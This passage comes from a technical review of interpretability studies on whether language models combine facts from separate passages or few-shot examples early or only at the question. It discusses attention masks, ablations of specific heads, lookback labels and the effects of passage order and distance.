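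The fall to 2 per cent is unsurprising, because that replacement removes the only clear evidence for the past tense. The last row is more informative because accuracy roughly halved even though the final separator still received three clear past-tense examples. The model had encoded these without any ambiguous examples nearby. New verbs alone probably don't explain the drop, since swapping in other valid examples was harmless in the standard tasks. A clear example apparently affects the answer more if the model has encoded it after ambiguous ones.

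### Blocking all attention between examples

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the reason in how the model represents the task. It uses function vectors, which are summed outputs of selected attention heads at the last token of a few-shot prompt. Adding a function vector to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task on a prompt with no examples, such as answering "Germany" with "Berlin". The paper measures a vector's quality by the accuracy it produces when added at the best layer and strength.

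Their mask blocks attention between examples, and between the examples and the new input. Tokens within an example can still attend to one another, and the last token can attend to everything. They tested three Gemma-2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three Llama-3 models (1, 3 and 8 billion). The prompts had three, five or ten examples and covered five ordinary tasks and five ambiguous ones. In the ambiguous prompts, about two thirds of the examples fitted more than one task, and each type of ambiguous prompt came in two orders. This gives 90 combinations of model, task and prompt for ordinary tasks and 180 for ambiguous ones.

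Attention between examples could improve the vector by changing where the last token attends (through queries and keys) or what it receives (through values). To separate these, Wang and colleagues took each part from either the masked or the intact model. Let $F(a,b)$ be the vector's accuracy, where $a$ refers to queries and keys, $b$ to values, 0 to the masked model and 1 to the intact one. The contribution of queries and keys is the average gain from restoring them first or second:

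$$\phi_{QK}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

The contribution of values has the same form. The table counts a contribution when it is at least 0.05, or 5 points of accuracy:

| What improved the function vector | Ordinary tasks | Ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys only | 25 | 93 |
| Values only | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 12 | 53 |
| Neither | 48 | 31 |
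| Total | 90 | 180 |

Unmasked attention improved the vector in 83 per cent of the ambiguous combinations but 47 per cent of the ordinary ones. "Neither" includes any cases where unmasked attention made the vector worse, so a result of "neither" doesn't mean the mask had no effect.

In one ambiguous past-tense test on Gemma-2 2B, three of the ten examples were clear. When attention between examples was masked, those three received 32 per cent of the attention that the relevant heads gave to examples, close to an even share. Without the mask, they received 61 per cent. On ordinary tasks, removing the mask mainly reduced the heads' bias toward the most recent examples.

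The final combination still happens at the last token. In both the masked and the unmasked model, a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples closely matched the full function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in Gemma-2 2B. Attention between examples mostly changed the weights in that sum.

These results agree with Bakalova and colleagues' finding that examples affect one another's representations and that this matters most under ambiguity. They also extend it to a second model family and a different way of blocking attention. However, the two studies share two authors, and Wang and colleagues measured the quality of an extracted vector instead of accuracy on the original prompt. Their mask also isolates the new input, so attention between examples may not account for the whole effect.

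*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides separate evidence from sentence classification with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, early heads attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Their output contributes to a signal at the end of the prompt that some label has repeated. This signal makes later heads more likely to retrieve a label. Disabling sixteen of the early heads moved the signal about halfway to its level in prompts without repeats, while disabling sixteen random heads barely changed it. Whether a label has repeated depends only on the examples, but the model matches the new sentence to the right label only after reading that sentence.

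### Why examples may differ from factual passages

One interpretation is that the model combines information before it sees the question when doing so would help with any question that could follow. The examples in a few-shot prompt all demonstrate the same task, so once the model has read that Moldova goes with Chisinau, it can interpret "Georgia" as a country, whatever the new input is. Combining a fact about a film with one about a birthplace helps only with certain questions, and the number of pairs to combine would grow rapidly if the model prepared for all of them. On this view, the few-shot results are consistent with the half-point loss that Peng and colleagues found when they masked attention between two gold passages.

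No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also used different models and blocking methods. Peng and colleagues blocked attention between two passages in a long prompt, whereas the few-shot experiments blocked it between every pair of examples in a short one.

*APE* encoded passages separately in retrieval prompts and examples separately in few-shot prompts. Without repairs, average performance fell by 4.9 per cent on the retrieval tasks and 49.0 per cent on the few-shot tasks. However, in the retrieval tests, the separately encoded version received two to ten times as much text, which could have offset some of its loss. The few-shot tests also included mathematical word problems, which require longer reasoning.

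Adjusting the attention sinks and attention weights raised performance to 98 per cent of the full-attention level with passages and 93 per cent with examples. Much of the original difference could therefore be removed without restoring attention between examples. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the adjusted method matched full attention on two of four few-shot tasks and came within about 3 points on the others. When there are many clear examples, the model may have little need to interpret one in light of another.

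A direct test would use the same model, prompt length and mask for few-shot examples and factual passages, and vary only whether the shared information is useful for every question. One set of few-shot prompts could mix examples from many tasks, so that only the new input shows which task applies. If the interpretation is right, blocking attention between examples should reduce accuracy less in these prompts than in prompts with a single task. A set of factual passages could all depend on a convention stated in the first one, such as a code for place names. Blocking later passages from attending to the first should then reduce accuracy more than blocking attention between two unrelated facts that only the question connects. Zhang and colleagues already apply one mask to both retrieved passages and solved examples, but the two come from different tasks with different scoring, so comparing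 the drops in their scores would not isolate this factor.

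## Joining facts at the words of the question

A model that joins facts at question time can do so before the last token of the prompt. In the invented example, the words "the director of *The Salt Orchard*" are enough to identify Ilse Maren, so the model could retrieve her name at those words, before it reaches "born" and well before it predicts a town.

In *Read the Route*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found attention heads that work this way in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. At the words that describe an unnamed entity, these heads draw information from the places where the passages name that entity. Liu and colleagues call them addressing heads and use them in a search system that finds passages for multi-hop questions without generating any text.

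### Finding the heads

Qwen3-4B has 1,152 attention heads, 32 in each of its 36 layers. To score a head, Liu and colleagues measured how much of its output at a question token came from the mentions of a given entity. Let $c_j$ be the part of that output that comes from token $j$: the token's value vector, multiplied by its attention weight and by the head's output matrix. If the entity's mentions occupy the positions $M$, the score is

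$$\text{score}=\frac{\left\|\sum_{j\in M}c_j\right\|}{\left\|\sum_{\text{all }j}c_j\right\|}$$

An entity's score is the size of its mentions' contribution to a head's output, divided by the size of the head's whole output. This is more informative than the attention weight, because a token with a large weight can still contribute little if its value vector is short. The entity's pointer score is its highest score at any word of the question, standardised across the candidate entities and averaged over a set of heads.

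They chose the heads using automatically generated tests, which they call probes. Each probe contains a passage, the nine passages most similar to it, and a question that uses one of the passage's descriptions of an entity. The eight heads that ranked the right entity highest across 600 probes, all in layers 18 to 22, became the addressing heads. On 400 new probes, these heads jointly ranked the right entity first 59 per cent of the time.

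The heads could have been matching descriptions to names that the model knew from training. To check, Liu and colleagues edited 300 probes whose passage also mentioned a second entity of the same type. A made-up name ranked first in 25 per cent of the probes when it replaced the described entity, and in 3 per cent when it replaced the other entity. The heads therefore use the text. Familiar names may still help them, since 25 per cent is far below 59 per cent, but the competing entity may also have made these probes harder.

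### Switching the heads off

A head can point to the right entity without the model using its output. Liu and colleagues tested this with mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, so that the head adds nothing specific to the prompt. They used the probes and 304 two-hop MuSiQue questions, each with its two gold passages and four irrelevant ones. They asked each MuSiQue question in two forms, one describing the bridge entity and one naming it. The accuracies are in per cent:

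| Heads ablated | Probes | Bridge described | Bridge named |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 40.1 | 62.5 |
| Eight addressing heads, at every token | 48.5 | 19.7 | 53.6 |
| Eight addressing heads, at the description's words only | | 27.0 | |
| Eight addressing heads, at as many other tokens | | 37.2 | |
| Eight random heads from layers 18 to 22 | 73.7 to 75.0 | 36.1 to 38.1 | 59.5 to 61.2 |

The model lost half its accuracy (20.4 percentage points) when the question described the bridge, but only about a seventh (8.9 points) when the question named it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between these losses is 3.9 to 19.1 points. The model evidently depends on these heads most when it has to work out who or what the question refers to.

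The loss of 8.9 points is still larger than the loss from random heads, so the addressing heads must also do something else. One possibility is that a question always describes its answer. "Where was Ilse Maren born?" names the bridge, but the model still has to find the town that fits the description.

Ablating the heads only at the description's words lowered accuracy by almost a third (13.2 points). Ablating them at the same number of other tokens lowered it by 3.0 points. The first ablation left the heads intact at every passage token and at the last token of the prompt, so these results are good evidence that the model resolves the description while reading it.

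The ablation is weaker evidence about where the model combines the two facts. These heads find Maren, but the model still has to find Tromsø, and it could do that at "born", at the last token or at some token in between. The ablation also doesn't rule out early integration, because the pointer score counts every mention of an entity and Maren's name appears in both passages. If the heads draw on her name in the film passage, the model is making the connection at the question. If they draw on her name in the birth passage, that token may already contain information about the film. Liu and colleagues describe the first route, in which the information comes from the passage that supports the description, but the ablation doesn't distinguish between the two routes.

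### Removing a head and masking a connection

In CAFE, Peng and colleagues used a mask to stop the question from attending to a gold passage, which removes a source of information, whereas mean ablation removes a component that may draw on many sources. When Liu and colleagues ablated the heads at every token, they also changed how the model processed the passages, so some of the 20.4-point loss could come from processing before the question. Restricting the ablation to the description avoids this, but it still removes any information the heads take from other words of the question or from the instructions.

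A question-to-passage mask shows which passage the question needs, but it cuts off every head that reads the passage, whatever that head does. It also raises the attention weights on the remaining tokens. Mean ablation avoids this because it replaces a head's output with an average and leaves the softmax unchanged, but that average may not suit the prompt.

A test could combine the two methods by blocking attention only in the eight heads, and only from the description to the bridge entity's name in one passage at a time. That would show whether the description depends on the film passage or the birth passage. Liu and colleagues didn't run this test.

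### Later bridges and the last token

A question with three or four hops contains one description inside another, as in "the country containing the birthplace of the director of *The Salt Orchard*". To see whether one pass through the model could identify each unnamed entity, Liu and colleagues placed the gold passages of such MuSiQue questions among ten passages and ranked the entities that the question didn't name. They scored the entities in two ways, taking either the highest score at any word of the question or the score at its last token. The table gives the percentage of questions in which the bridge ranked among the top five:

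| Bridge entity | Highest score at any word | Score at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Second bridge, three-hop questions | 85.3 | 52.3 |
| Third bridge, four-hop questions | 85.0 | 36.2 |
| All bridges, three-hop questions | 79.8 | 42.3 |
| All bridges, four-hop questions | 75.6 | 16.5 |

The figure fell from 85.3 to 52.3 per cent when Liu and colleagues discarded the scores at the earlier words. The model's computation was the same in both cases, so this is not an ablation result. The drop shows that the heads' output at the last token is a poor guide to the later bridges, not that the model needs the earlier words to find them.

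The score may also miss information that the last token has about a bridge, because it counts only what a head takes directly from the passages' mentions. If "Orchard" in the question already contains Maren's name, the last token can get the name from there without attending to the passages, and the score would be low.

Across individual words, each bridge's highest score fell within its own description 2.2 to 2.7 times as often as expected from the description's length. At the words describing the second bridge in a three-hop question, that bridge was the top-ranked entity 64 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent by chance. For the third bridge in a four-hop question, the figures were 53.5 and 23 per cent. Different entities therefore tend to score highly at different descriptions, but far from reliably.

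In *AttentionRetriever*, Fu, Do and colleagues (2026) found a related order across layers. They ranked MuSiQue paragraphs by the attention they received from the question in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the model they report in most detail, the paragraph for the first step ranked relatively high in earlier layers, and the paragraphs for later steps rose in later layers. This order would fit question-time joining, with the model first finding Maren and then using her name to find the birth passage. But Fu and colleagues only observed attention without blocking any of it, so the pattern doesn't show that the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

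A similar sequence appears when models recall both facts from training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge entity is readable at the first relation word of the question, and evidence for the final answer builds up at the second. This order may not hold for longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that on recall questions with more hops, models behave in ways that are hard to reconcile with completing one hop after another in successive layers.

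### The heads need the passages in context

Liu and colleagues also tested their heads with isolated encoding. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score that is 1 when the right entity ranks first, ½ when it ranks second, and so on. The MuSiQue column covers 304 bridge entities.

| How the model encodes the prompt | Probes | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Passages and question together | 0.734 | 0.705 |
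| Each passage separately | 0.512 | 0.470 |
| Question separately | 0.482 | 0.440 |
| Both separately | 0.332 | 0.323 |
| Chance | 0.169 | 0.160 |

Encoding each passage separately made the heads much worse at finding the right entity. Each probe describes its target using one passage, so it gives the model no two facts to combine. The drop therefore doesn't show that the heads rely on early integration. The drop looks more like the damage in KV Packet, where isolated encoding also ruined performance on direct questions. Position numbers can't explain it, because every version kept the positions of the original prompt.

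The row for the separately encoded question shows how the addressing heads perform when the question's tokens pass through the lower layers without access to the passages. The heads match these tokens to entities poorly, which suggests that the description's words normally pick up information from the passages in lower layers, before the addressing heads act. Resolving a description therefore seems to take several steps even within the question.

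The same selection procedure also found useful heads in two other Qwen3 models and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from the CAFE experiment. In Llama, these heads were in layers 13 and 14 of 32. Each set of heads improved the search system's results by 6.8 to 8.8 points, but Liu and colleagues report ablations only for Qwen3-4B.

### Two lookups in a three-layer model

It is hard to trace every step of an answer in a model as large as Qwen3-4B. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller transformer, with three layers and one attention head per layer, so that they could follow the complete computation. Its inputs contained only pairs of arbitrary tokens. In the invented example, two of these pairs would be "Orchard Maren" and "Maren Tromsø". Each prompt interleaved the pairs from five two-step chains and ended with the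 first token of one chain. The model had to predict the last token of that chain. The pairings changed with every prompt, so the model couldn't memorise the answers.

After training, the model predicted the right token essentially every time, in three steps:

1. In the first layer, the second token of each pair copies the token before it. "Maren" now also carries "Orchard", and "Tromsø" also carries "Maren".
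2. In the second layer, the final "Orchard", which serves as the question, attends to the token that carries a copy of "Orchard". It finds "Maren" and copies it.
3. In the third layer, the final token uses "Maren" to find the token that carries a copy of "Maren". This is "Tromsø", the answer.

In what Guo and colleagues call the sequential query mechanism, information moves only within each pair before the question, and the model combines the two pairs at the question token. Masking attention from one pair to another should therefore not hurt performance, but stopping the question from attending to the first pair should make the model fail.

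Early integration was possible in this task too. Earlier theoretical work had described a solution in which "Tromsø" attends to the first "Maren" in the second layer and copies "Orchard" from it. The final "Orchard" can then attend directly to "Tromsø" in the third layer. The pairs of each chain always came in the order that allows this, but the model learned the sequential solution. Both solutions need three layers for two hops, so early integration would not have reduced the number of layers here. For a chain of $k$ hops, the sequential solution needs $k+1$ layers, while early integration needs a number that grows only with $\log k$. A model trained on long chains might therefore be more likely to combine facts early.

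The small model switched abruptly to the right answer at around training step 800. Over roughly the first 400 steps, it had moved toward guessing among the five possible endings. It had learned to rule out bridge tokens, which appear as the second token of one pair and the first token of another. It did this by collecting the first tokens of all the earlier pairs at the tokens of later pairs, but this didn't connect any chain.

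A simplified model with three adjustable numbers helps explain the jump. Let $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be the strengths of the three steps, and let $N$ be the length of the prompt. Substituting each step into the next gives these approximate attention weights:

$$w_1=\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N},\qquad w_2=\frac{e^{\beta w_1}}{e^{\beta w_1}+2N},\qquad w_3=\frac{e^{\gamma w_1w_2}}{e^{\gamma w_1w_2}+2N}$$

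The model answers correctly when $w_3$ is large, but $\gamma$ has little effect while $w_1$ and $w_2$ are small, and $\beta$ has little effect while $w_1$ is small. So improving one step helps little until the others work, and then all three improve together. When Guo and colleagues trained this simplified model, it had the abrupt jump without the earlier period of guessing, which supports their view that the sequential lookup causes the jump.

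### From three layers to large models

Guo and colleagues then gave large models short chains in ordinary language. One type of prompt names a man's son and that son's child, then stops where the model has to name the man's grandchild. With a single chain, Llama-2 7B predicted the right name. Adding one irrelevant chain roughly halved the probability it gave that name. With more irrelevant chains, the right ending was about as likely as any particular wrong one, which resembles the small model's guessing phase.

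Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 1,000 prompts, each with one irrelevant chain. The fine-tuned model answered correctly with as many as five chains in the prompt. They had predicted this, because the sequential lookup works for any number of chains.

These results show that the large model behaves like the small one, but not that it uses the same mechanism. Guo and colleagues didn't trace attention in Llama-2, and a model that combined facts early could also ignore extra chains. The small model's question is a single token, which is also the last token of the prompt, so experiments on it can't show whether a model joins facts at a description or at the end of the question.

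The guessing result also matters for the earlier experiments, because a model that only picks a plausible ending could still answer many HotpotQA questions. The irrelevant passages often contain no other plausible answer. Such a model wouldn't be joining facts at all, and masking attention between passages wouldn't change its score. Llama-2 7B may be an extreme case, though. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the right ending a higher probability when there were more irrelevant chains, and Guo and colleagues suggest that these stronger models are closer to learning the sequential lookup.

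### Labels that later tokens can follow

In the three-layer model, the representation of "Tromsø" must include a copy of "Maren" before the model can find "Tromsø" from the question. The model therefore does useful processing while reading the passages, even though it doesn't combine facts from different pairs at that stage. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports a more elaborate version of this mechanism in large models.

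The experiments used short, specially written stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 stories whose questions it answered correctly.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, an internal label for whether it came first or second of its kind. The model later uses these labels in what they call a lookback. It puts one copy of a label, the address, at an earlier token beside some useful information, the payload, and another copy, the pointer, at a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention copies the payload to the later token.

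Answering a question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks. The labels "second character" and "second object" lead to the label "second drink", and that label leads to the word "coffee". The layers overlap somewhat:

| Layers | Where in the prompt | What the tokens carry |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | Characters and objects in the story | Their own labels |
| 33 to 38 | Drinks in the story | The labels of the matching character and object, and the drink's own label |
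| 34 to 52 | Last token of the prompt | The label of the right drink |
| From 56 | Last token of the prompt | The drink itself |

The evidence comes from copying internal vectors from one run of the model into another. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". In another story, the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the run on the other story into the run on the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as we would expect if the vector contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was not the right answer in either run. The vector must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

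Prakash and colleagues suggest that models work this way because labelling facts so that later tokens can retrieve them takes less computation than preparing an answer to every possible question, and because the same labels work for many questions. This fits the previous section's explanation of why few-shot examples share general information about a task.

The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the Qwen model also showed it in a version with three characters. It may not apply to smaller models, many of which did poorly on the stories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72 per cent of questions correctly in the basic version, but only 31 per cent when the story also included who could see whom.

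### Organising facts without combining them

These experiments support a position between early integration and no exchange of information before the question. On this view, the model organises facts as it reads, linking a town to the person born there, labelling people and objects, and perhaps recording that a name has appeared before. But it doesn't work out that Tromsø is the birthplace of the film's director until it reads a question that requires that fact.

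Some of this organising takes place within a single passage, where a passage-to-passage mask can't affect it. The rest may depend on earlier passages. A character can be the second one only if there was a first, so an ordering ID for a later passage may need information from an earlier one. The possibilities differ in what "Tromsø" would carry before the question and in what the masks would do:

| What happens before the question | What "Tromsø" carries | Birth passage can't attend to film passage | Question can't attend to film passage |
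|---|---|---|---|
| Early integration | Birthplace of the director of *The Salt Orchard* | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Organisation across passages | Birthplace of Maren, with a label that depends on earlier text | Accuracy may fall | Accuracy falls |
| Organisation within each passage | Birthplace of Maren | No change | Accuracy falls |

The CAFE scores fell by half a point under the first mask and by 12.5 points under the second. This pattern fits either of the last two rows better than the first row.

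Prakash and colleagues provide some evidence that this kind of information passes between sentences before the question. Some of their stories end with one sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla's actions and another stating that Carla can't observe Bob's. The researchers stopped the second sentence from attending to the first, to the preceding story sentence, or to both, and then restored the connections one layer at a time. Each block interfered with the model's tracking of who knew what. Much of the early effect probably came from the second sentence losing the characters' labels. Prakash and colleagues think that this sentence also collects information about the observed character, but they call this speculative. The sentences also refer to one another much more closely than two Wikipedia passages usually do.

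Isolated encoding could disrupt such labels badly. If the model encodes ten passages separately, each may have its own "first" character, and a pointer to the first character would match all ten. This could harm direct questions as well as multi-hop ones, but nobody has measured how much of the loss from isolated encoding it explains. KV Packet's boundary tokens recovered most of that loss on HotpotQA, even though they put the same vectors around every passage and so are very unlikely to have given the passages distinct labels. Confused labels are therefore unlikely to be the main problem on HotpotQA, perhaps because names such as "Ilse Maren" already distinguish the entities in different passages.

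The labels in these stories also have to work for any question, because the story comes before the question. If the question came first, the model could mark the relevant facts as it read them.

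## Changing the order of passages and question

If the question comes first, every token in the passages can attend to it. Like masking, moving text changes what information a token can use, but the model still processes an ordinary prompt, without removed connections or inflated attention weights. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) changed the order to study how Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct picks an item from a list. The model tests the items after reading the question if the question comes last, but marks the matching item while reading the list if the question comes first.

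### Testing items at the end or marking them while reading

A typical prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, and asks for the fruit. The model answered 99.3 per cent of 1,024 such prompts correctly whether the question came before or after the list, so accuracy alone does not show any difference in method.

When the question comes last, some attention heads in the middle layers attend from the last token to the item that fits the question. Sen Sharma and colleagues call these filter heads. The heads' queries at the last token encode the test, such as "is this a fruit?". When the researchers moved these queries into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle, the model chose the fruit in that list 86 per cent of the time. They also blocked the 79 filter heads, less than 2 per cent of the total, by letting them attend from the last token only to the start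 of the prompt. Accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly fell to 22.5 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent when they blocked random heads.

Filter heads don't handle every kind of question. Blocking the heads found for counting left 90 per cent of the answers correct, and blocking those found for checking whether a kind of item was present left 99 per cent.

When the question came first, moving the queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that the model had already stored a match flag in the vectors of the right item. To test this, they replaced each item's vectors in every layer with vectors for the same word in a neutral text. After this replacement, accuracy was 46 per cent with the question first and 96 per cent with the question last.

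The 96 per cent result is also relevant to early integration. The word "peach" worked almost as well when its vectors came from an unrelated text, so the items needed little or no information from one another when the question came last. But picking out a fruit requires only one item, much as a single-hop question requires only one passage.

The flag-swapping experiment goes further, because it makes the model choose an item that nobody asked for. Suppose the list contains a peach, a scooter, a trumpet and an oak, and the question asks for the vehicle. The researchers made two changes:

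1. They copied the vectors of the last two tokens, at one layer, from a run on the same list that asked for the fruit.
2. They replaced the vectors of every item in all layers. The trumpet's new vectors came from a run that asked for a musical instrument, so they carried a match flag. The other items' vectors came from runs that asked for something else, so they carried none.

When the question came first, the model consistently chose the trumpet if the first change was in an early or middle layer, even though a trumpet answers neither the vehicle question nor the fruit question. In late layers, the first change copied the answer from the fruit run.

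The second change made almost no difference when the question came last. The causal mask makes this nearly inevitable, because if two prompts begin with the same list, its items have the same vectors in both, whatever question follows. This half of the experiment therefore checks the procedure, and the test with neutral text is better evidence about prompts that end with the question.

Sen Sharma and colleagues caution that the model doesn't rely only on flags when the question comes first. When queries from question-first prompts were moved into question-last prompts, they still selected the right kind of item in 40 per cent of cases. The model uses the two methods in parallel, and the order of the text affects which one dominates.

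A match flag shows that a model can combine earlier text with later text and store the result for use at the end of the prompt. Early integration would require the same ability, but without a question to indicate what is relevant. In a multi-hop prompt that begins with the question, the model could flag "Maren" in the film passage as the relevant director, then use that flag when processing the birth passage. If so, a passage-to-passage mask should reduce performance more than it does when the question comes last. The list experiments don't test this because none of their questions requires two facts.

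### Gold passages in reasoning order and in reverse

Huang and colleagues kept the question last and moved the gold passages. They compared the forward order, which follows the chain of reasoning, with the backward order on 2,417 MuSiQue questions, each with two to four hops and up to 20 passages. They tested each model as released and after fine-tuning on about 20,000 MuSiQue questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the dataset's original order. It also shows the order gap, which is the forward score minus the backward score in points, calculated from the published differences.

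| Model | Accuracy, as released | Order gap | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.9 | −0.8 | 27.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.4 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.8 | 1.6 | 50.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.6 | 2.5 | 58.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.1 | −0.4 | 64.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.2 | −1.7 | 33.1 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.7 | 2.4 | 54.6 | 3.7 |
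| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4 | −1.5 | 63.5 | 3.4 |

As released, four models did better in the forward order and four in the backward order, but sampling error could explain the differences. After fine-tuning, all eight did better in the forward order. The gold passages in the training data followed neither order, so the preference didn't come from training on forward-ordered examples.

Huang and colleagues conclude that order makes little difference to models without fine-tuning. But in their own test on 5,234 two-hop questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama-3.1-8B as released scored 55.0 per cent in the backward order and 48.4 in the forward order. The gap is too large to be chance, and Peng and colleagues used the same model for CAFE.

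### Reasoning order or position

A performance gap between the two orders isn't enough to show early integration, because the model could combine the passages early in either order. Better performance in the forward order would be evidence only if the model combines the passages more effectively when the birth passage comes second than when the film passage does. That is plausible, because in the forward order the combined fact would form at "Tromsø", which is also the answer.

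The position of the answer passage is a simpler explanation. The forward order puts it last among the gold passages, closer to the question. When Huang and colleagues shuffled each prompt 20 times, Qwen2.5-7B's attention to a single passage generally peaked in the shuffles that put the answer passage near the end. A model that joins the facts only when it reaches the question could therefore also do better in the forward order.

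The forward advantage also appears in Flan-T5, whose encoder lets every passage attend to every other. Four of the five sizes did better in the forward order by 3.5 to 4.7 points, while the fifth showed almost no difference. If the advantage came from the causal mask, Flan-T5 shouldn't have it. T0 models also have an encoder without a causal mask, but they were trained on a narrower collection of data and showed no forward advantage. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage to training data.

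Some of the questions are a poor test of the effect of order because the model barely uses the first passage. Huang and colleagues removed that passage and looked at questions where fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B couldn't give the first fact without it. Accuracy fell from 63.9 to 36.2 per cent on two-hop questions, but only from 57.7 to 54.4 per cent on three-hop ones. A comparison limited to two-hop questions would be more informative, especially if it kept the answer passage in a fixed place and moved the other gold passage from one side of it to the other.

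Writing out the reasoning mattered much more than order in some tests. On another set of 1,549 two-hop questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.8 per cent when it had to answer at once and 49.5 per cent when it could write out its reasoning first. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 24.5 to 59.9 per cent. With written reasoning, order made a difference of less than 1.5 points in both models. This is what we would expect if the models join the passages during generation, since that doesn't depend on the order of the passages.

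### Distance between the gold passages

Distance might seem a better test than order, because a model processing one passage may be less able to use information from far back in the prompt. Huang and colleagues fixed the last gold passage at the end of the context and put zero to five irrelevant passages between each gold passage and the next. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B as released generally fell as the distance grew, while the fine-tuned versions were less affected.

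Huang and colleagues suggest that the last gold passage encodes part of the first, but less of it when the two are farther apart. They cite attention from the answer tokens as evidence. With no irrelevant passages between the gold passages, attention was highest for the last gold passage and decreased toward the first. With five in between, the first gold passage received more attention than any except the last. This pattern would arise if the model had to retrieve information from the first passage that the last no longer encoded. But Huang and colleagues only observed attention, and moving the gold passages apart also moved the earlier ones toward the middle of the prompt, where models tend to neglect text.

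Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tried to separate the effect of the distance between gold passages from the effect of their position in the prompt. They divided prompts of 18 passages into a beginning, middle and end of six each. In one test, they kept both gold passages in the same third and varied the distance between them from one to five places. In another, they put them in different thirds. The main results come from 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions and five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

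Changing the distance between the two passages within the same third of the input usually changed accuracy by 3 points or less, and by 1.9 on average. Moving both passages to another third changed it by 8.3 points on average. Qwen2.5-14B scored 35.7 per cent with both passages at the beginning, 28.2 in the middle and 27.6 at the end. The distances within a third are similar to those in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so position probably explains much of the decline they found.

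Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy changes in steps from one third to the next, but their distance test moves one passage by up to four places, while a change of third moves both by six or twelve. The change of third should therefore have a larger effect even if accuracy changed smoothly with position.

They also describe a "weakest link" effect, in which the less visible of the two passages limits accuracy. Ministral-8B scored 29.7 per cent with both gold passages at the beginning and 18.7 with both in the middle. With one in each position, it scored 21.5, below the average of 24.2. The effect isn't always so strong. Qwen2.5-14B scored 30.1 with the same split, about halfway between the average of its two scores with both passages in the same third and the lower of those scores.

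This pattern fits question-time joining, in which the model has to find both passages when it reads the question. If the later passage already carried the information from the earlier one, the model would mainly need to find the later one. The Ministral example can't separate these explanations because its later passage is also in the weaker position. A better test would put the earlier gold passage in the weak position and the later one in the strong position. Accuracy should stay high if the model has already combined the facts in the later passage, and fall if it still has to find both.

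The lack of a distance effect is only weak evidence against early integration. A model can attend to text one passage back or five passages back in a single step, so it might carry information equally well over both distances.

Zhang and colleagues also told the models which two passages to use, with an instruction that began "The answer is in Document X and Document Y." With both gold passages at the end, this raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points. They conclude that models often fail because they overlook a passage, and could combine the facts if they found them. But they acknowledge that the instruction may also make the facts easier to combine, because it narrows 18 passages to two. Finding the passages can't be the only difficulty, because Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 40.5 per cent when given just the gold passages, compared with 23.3 per cent when given all 18. Strict scoring,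 which required an exact match, lowered both figures.

### Letting passages attend forward

An experimenter can remove the causal mask over the prompt instead of moving text, so that each prompt token attends to later prompt tokens as well as earlier ones. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models with this two-way attention on the same data as before, and kept the causal mask for the answer. The 2WikiMultiHopQA results below come from models fine-tuned only on MuSiQue.

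| Test questions | Model | Accuracy, causal mask | Accuracy, two-way attention | Order gap, causal mask | Order gap, two-way attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 65.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, compositional | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.8 | 61.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, compositional | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 62.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
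| 2WikiMultiHopQA, inference | Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 | 41.0 | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, inference | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 56.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

All eight models in the MuSiQue experiment improved, by 0.5 points (Qwen2.5 14B) to 7.8 points (Llama 3.2 1B), and the order gap shrank in every one. Early integration predicts this if the causal mask had been limiting it, because the model can now use either gold passage when processing the other.

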